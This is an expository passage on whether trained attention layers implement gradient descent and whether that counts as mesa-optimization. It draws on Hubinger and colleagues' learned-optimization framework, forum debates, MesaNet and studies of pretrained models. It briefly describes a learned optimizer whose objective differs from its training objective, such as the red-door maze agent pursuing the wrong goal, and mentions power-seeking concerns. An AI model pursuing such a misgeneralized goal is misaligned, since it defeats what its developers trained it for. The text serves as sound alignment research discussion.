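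Recent work on softmax attention has moved to classification. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) place the inputs on a unit sphere and label each one by the nearest of several hidden directions, which change from prompt to prompt. On the sphere, the exponential in an example's softmax weight depends only on the distance between the example and the query, so it measures their similarity. Without the softmax denominator, this exponential gives a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a model built from these similarities instead of a linear one. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials adapts the step size to the prompt, making it smaller when many examples lie near the query. Linear attention can't adapt its step size in this way, as the two hand-worked prompts showed.

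This construction shows what softmax attention can do. The evidence that training produces such a solution is experimental. The trained layers behaved much like the constructed ones, and softmax attention outperformed linear attention on harder versions of the task.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, find an exact match for two classes. With labels of ±1, write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ and consider the exponential loss Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) of a linear classifier θ. Its negative gradient divided by the loss is

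Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ)

This is a softmax-weighted average of the zᵢ, which is what a softmax attention layer computes. Each layer can therefore take one step of normalized gradient descent exactly.

Zhang and Cao go further than a construction and also prove that a single softmax layer converges in training to a unique minimizer that takes such a step. Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives the multi-step algorithm. However, they train the layer to match the output of one ordinary gradient step, so the proof doesn't establish whether training on the correct answers alone would lead to the same algorithm.

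## Whether the result shows a learned optimizer

The theorem describes a trained network whose predictions exactly match those of one step of gradient descent, an optimization algorithm. This might suggest that training has produced an optimizer inside the network. AI safety researchers call such an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that its objective could differ from the one the network was trained on.

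### What a mesa-optimizer is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights. In the paper's terms, the training algorithm is the base optimizer. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is the mesa-objective.

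Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to look for red things, in which case it would skilfully navigate to other red objects in a maze with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a system could perform powerful optimization that its programmers never intended.

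"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition, because its designer, not the cap itself, searched for a way to do that.

Mahankali and colleagues make no claim about mesa-optimization. The dispute began over the layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained in 2022, whose behaviour the theorem explains. To get from the theorem to mesa-optimizers in language models, one needs four claims:

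1. The layer's output equals that of a gradient step.
2. Computing this output counts as optimizing.
3. The layer represents the objective that it optimizes.
4. Large language models learn from their prompts in the same way.

The proof establishes the first claim for every lowest-loss setting of the layer. The other three need separate arguments.

### One step without a search

Matching predictions alone can't settle the second claim, but this layer is simple enough to inspect. It computes the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which gives a gradient step from zero but is also just a measure of how the inputs and labels correlate. The layer doesn't generate candidate solutions or compare their scores.

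The layer also lacks feedback, because it never compares a prediction with a label. Repeated gradient descent uses the current model's error on each example, u·xᵢ − yᵢ, to make each update. A single step starts from u = 0, where every prediction is zero and the error is just −yᵢ.

Suppose a one-dimensional prompt has two examples, both with input 3 and label 6, and the step size is 1/5. A slope of 2 fits both examples perfectly, but the layer's slope is 36/5 = 7.2. L, half the summed squared error on the prompt's examples, rises from 36 at the starting slope of 0 to about 243. A second gradient step would move the slope in the opposite direction, but the layer takes only one.

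The theorem doesn't cover the multi-layer constructions, in which each later step depends on the errors that the previous steps left. For those deeper networks, it seems reasonable to view a single step as part of a search, with further layers supplying the rest.

### Whether the layer contains an objective

The AI Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* summarised the 2022 experiments, and commenters disagreed about what the results meant. The commenter davidad called them "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", while nostalgebraist thought that calling such a network an optimizer was vacuous.

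Nostalgebraist argued that the trained transformers contain only the formula for a gradient step on one particular loss, unlike a program that can run gradient descent on any loss function it receives. Nobody can switch them from squared error to absolute error, because they contain no separate representation of the loss to replace. If such a program still counts as an optimizer, then every program does, since one can always find a function that the program's behavior maximizes.

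The layer in the theorem illustrates this well. Its effective predictor, u = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, is one gradient step from zero on the squared error. It is also one gradient step from zero on −Σᵢ yᵢ(u·xᵢ), a loss that rewards correlation and generally has no minimum. And it is the exact minimizer of

‖u‖²/(2η) − Σᵢ yᵢ(u·xᵢ)

The same computation is thus a crude first step towards minimising squared error and the complete solution for the correlation loss. The layer's weights and outputs give no reason to prefer either description. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives linear attention from the correlation loss and uses squared error to derive a different type of layer.

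Even retraining couldn't make the layer take a gradient step on absolute error. A step from zero on that loss would give η Σᵢ sign(yᵢ)xᵢ, and linear attention can't compute the sign of a label, whatever its weights.

One commenter argued that most concerns about optimizers, such as power-seeking, apply only when the objective is about consequences in the real world. The post's author defended the broader use of the word, answering that a definition restricted to power-seeking agents would exclude the base optimizer too. That is a good answer to the point about power, but it doesn't address nostalgebraist's objection, because an ordinary training loop does accept whatever loss the programmer supplies.

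The author largely agreed with that objection that an optimizer should be retargetable, but asked how retargetable it has to be. The author wondered whether it would be enough if the prompt could switch a network between three losses, or if one internal parameter selected the loss, and how much of a circuit someone could change before it became a different circuit. The author suspected that there might be no clear cutoff. This is probably right about intermediate cases, but single-layer linear attention is not one of them.

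Even if squared error on the prompt's examples counts as the layer's mesa-objective, the layer doesn't pursue it competently when inputs are much larger than in training. The case with input 3 shows that the layer then does badly on the prompt's own examples as well as on the query, whose error is the base objective. The agent that looks for red things, by contrast, would remain good at pursuing the wrong goal.

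### How much the architecture decides

A critic on the same forum argued in 2023 that the match between linear attention and gradient descent is almost guaranteed, because one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation and a linear transformer can express any linear operation.

This is an overstatement if taken literally. The layer's prediction is linear in the query but not in the whole prompt, because doubling every example input and label quadruples the prediction. The layer's ability to express a gradient step also doesn't make that step optimal, so optimality needed a proof.

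Still, the critic is right that the result depends heavily on the layer being linear. The gradient step is optimal only because the layer cannot compute ridge regression. A more expressive layer would have a different best solution, which might not resemble gradient descent. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that training tends to produce optimizers rather than other solutions.

### Networks trained to predict the next element

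Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for learned optimizers in larger networks, calling them mesa-optimizers after Hubinger and colleagues. They trained transformers to predict each next element of a synthetic sequence. In the simplest task, the next element is the current one multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix, different for each sequence, plus noise. A good predictor has to estimate that matrix from the sequence so far, and least squares is the natural method. In harder tasks, part of the state was hidden or the dynamics were nonlinear.

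A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly, this time with learned starting weights as well as a learned step size. Six-layer linear networks learned something more complicated but still highly structured. Sixteen numbers per attention head, instead of 3,200, reproduced their behaviour almost without loss.

The evidence for full transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, is less direct:

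- The first layer learned to combine neighbouring elements into one token, which produces the input-label pairs that a regression needs.
- In the later layers, linear attention could replace softmax attention with little loss of accuracy when the elements had enough dimensions.
- The error of a seven-layer network fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an algorithm that the researchers had constructed. This algorithm gradually improves a preconditioner and then takes a gradient step. They had tuned it for accuracy, not for resemblance to the network.
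- Simple linear readouts of the network's activations recovered the next element and the preconditioned inputs more accurately at greater depth.

Together these findings make a learned least-squares method plausible, but they don't identify the algorithm the way the weights of a single linear layer do. Several good least-squares methods could produce similar error curves, and a readout shows that information is present in the activations but not that the network uses it. The data also made least squares the right answer from the start. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the result as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that work outside this controlled setting is needed.

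The experiment answers a common complaint that earlier studies trained networks explicitly on regression prompts. These transformers were trained only to predict sequences, yet their error on regression prompts fell as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Their predictions were not very accurate, because they paired each label with both its own input and the unrelated input that followed.

### An optimizer built in by design

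The same paper introduces the mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves a regularised least-squares problem over all the keys and values so far. It computes the matrix inverse that linear attention cannot. On the simplest sequences, one mesa-layer had a much lower error than one layer of linear attention, which is further evidence that the single gradient step reflects a limit of the linear attention layer.

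The original version was too slow for large models. MesaNet, a language model built from an improved version, finds the solution with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations. Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text. The largest MesaNet roughly matched a transformer of the same size at predicting the next token. It was better at unscrambling words after 100 examples (10.1% correct against 7.0%) but worse at recalling information from its context (41.8% against 52.3%).

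The solver can also stop once its answer is accurate enough. With a suitable tolerance, it averaged about nine iterations instead of a fixed 30, and the model predicted text equally well.

Each layer of a MesaNet performs optimization, using an iterative solver with a stopping rule to minimize an explicit objective. But the engineers wrote the solver and chose squared error as the form of the objective. Training determines the keys and values, and therefore which regression problems the layers solve. According to the paper's discussion, training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

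MesaNet is an optimizer by design, so it is not an example of a learned optimizer, and its good results don't show that ordinary transformers learn to solve least-squares problems internally. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction for TreeQN, an agent whose design includes a tree search over plans.

### Pretrained language models

The 2023 critic also doubted that the regression experiments resemble what language models do with examples. A model that sees three countries with their capitals and then must complete "Germany" already learned in training that the capital is Berlin, so the examples mostly indicate which task to perform. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which replacing the labels in prompts with random ones did not greatly reduce performance. The layer in the theorem would fail with random labels, because the labels are its only source of information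 about the hidden weights.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning directly with gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B, using four text-classification datasets and one to eight examples. They either put the examples in the prompt or left them out and fine-tuned the model on them, updating the whole model or the value matrix of one layer. The two methods differed clearly in accuracy and in which next tokens received high probability. On a news-topic dataset, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and reaching 69% took 512 examples. Shen and colleagues describe 69% as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

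They also varied the order of the examples. A gradient step on all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so order makes no difference, and the same is true of the layer in the theorem. LLaMA's predictions varied considerably across ten orderings of the same eight examples, more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, for which order can matter. LLaMA therefore can't be computing exactly the theorem's sum over whole examples.

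Another of their arguments, based on sparsity, is weaker. At LLaMA's size, the hand-written construction from 2022 would have zeros in more than 99.99% of the entries of its key and query matrices, and LLaMA's real matrices are much denser. But dense matrices can compute the same gradient step, since rotating the key and query vectors together fills in the zeros without changing any prediction.

The update that Shen and colleagues tested also differs from the one in the theorem. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas the theorem's gradient step changes a small linear model that exists only in the activations. They could not search all of LLaMA for such an inner model, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

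In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined an influential claim by Dai and colleagues that GPT-style models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. The original evidence was that prompt examples and fine-tuning change a model's internal activations in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurements on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and added a baseline missing from the original study, a network with random weights that has never learned to use examples.

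| Average cosine similarity over five tasks | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention weights before the softmax | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The similarity in attention outputs is therefore no evidence for or against a learned mechanism. The attention weights provide weak evidence for one, since the trained model scores higher on three of the five tasks. Part of the original similarity came from a normalization step, which can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

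Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning adjusts a layer using gradients from later layers, but when a model reads a prompt, a layer's output can depend only on earlier ones. A variant of gradient descent that respects this constraint raised the average similarity in attention outputs over six tasks from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They note that their measurements don't test the different and weaker hypothesis that models perform gradient descent on a shallow inner model, as in the regression studies. They also note that gradient descent would be sensitive to order if it processed the examples one at a time, which limits what Shen and colleagues' argument can rule out.

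The question was still open when *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) included a section headed "Is ICL Due to Mesa-Optimization?", where ICL stands for in-context learning. Work since then has not settled it. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studies prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. It proves that self-attention with particular weights can combine the answers in much the same way as REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that follows the gradient of expected reward. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several pretrained models, attention was stronger on higher-scoring answers and the outputs moved towards them, but a model that simply imitates the best examples would do this too.

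A closer test of the theorem's relevance would give regression prompts to a pretrained model and compare its predictions with those of one gradient step. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes such a test for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but its reported results for pretrained models come from commercial models on a classification task. *Beyond the Black Box*, a January 2026 survey of language model theory, cites the one-step theorem but still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question.
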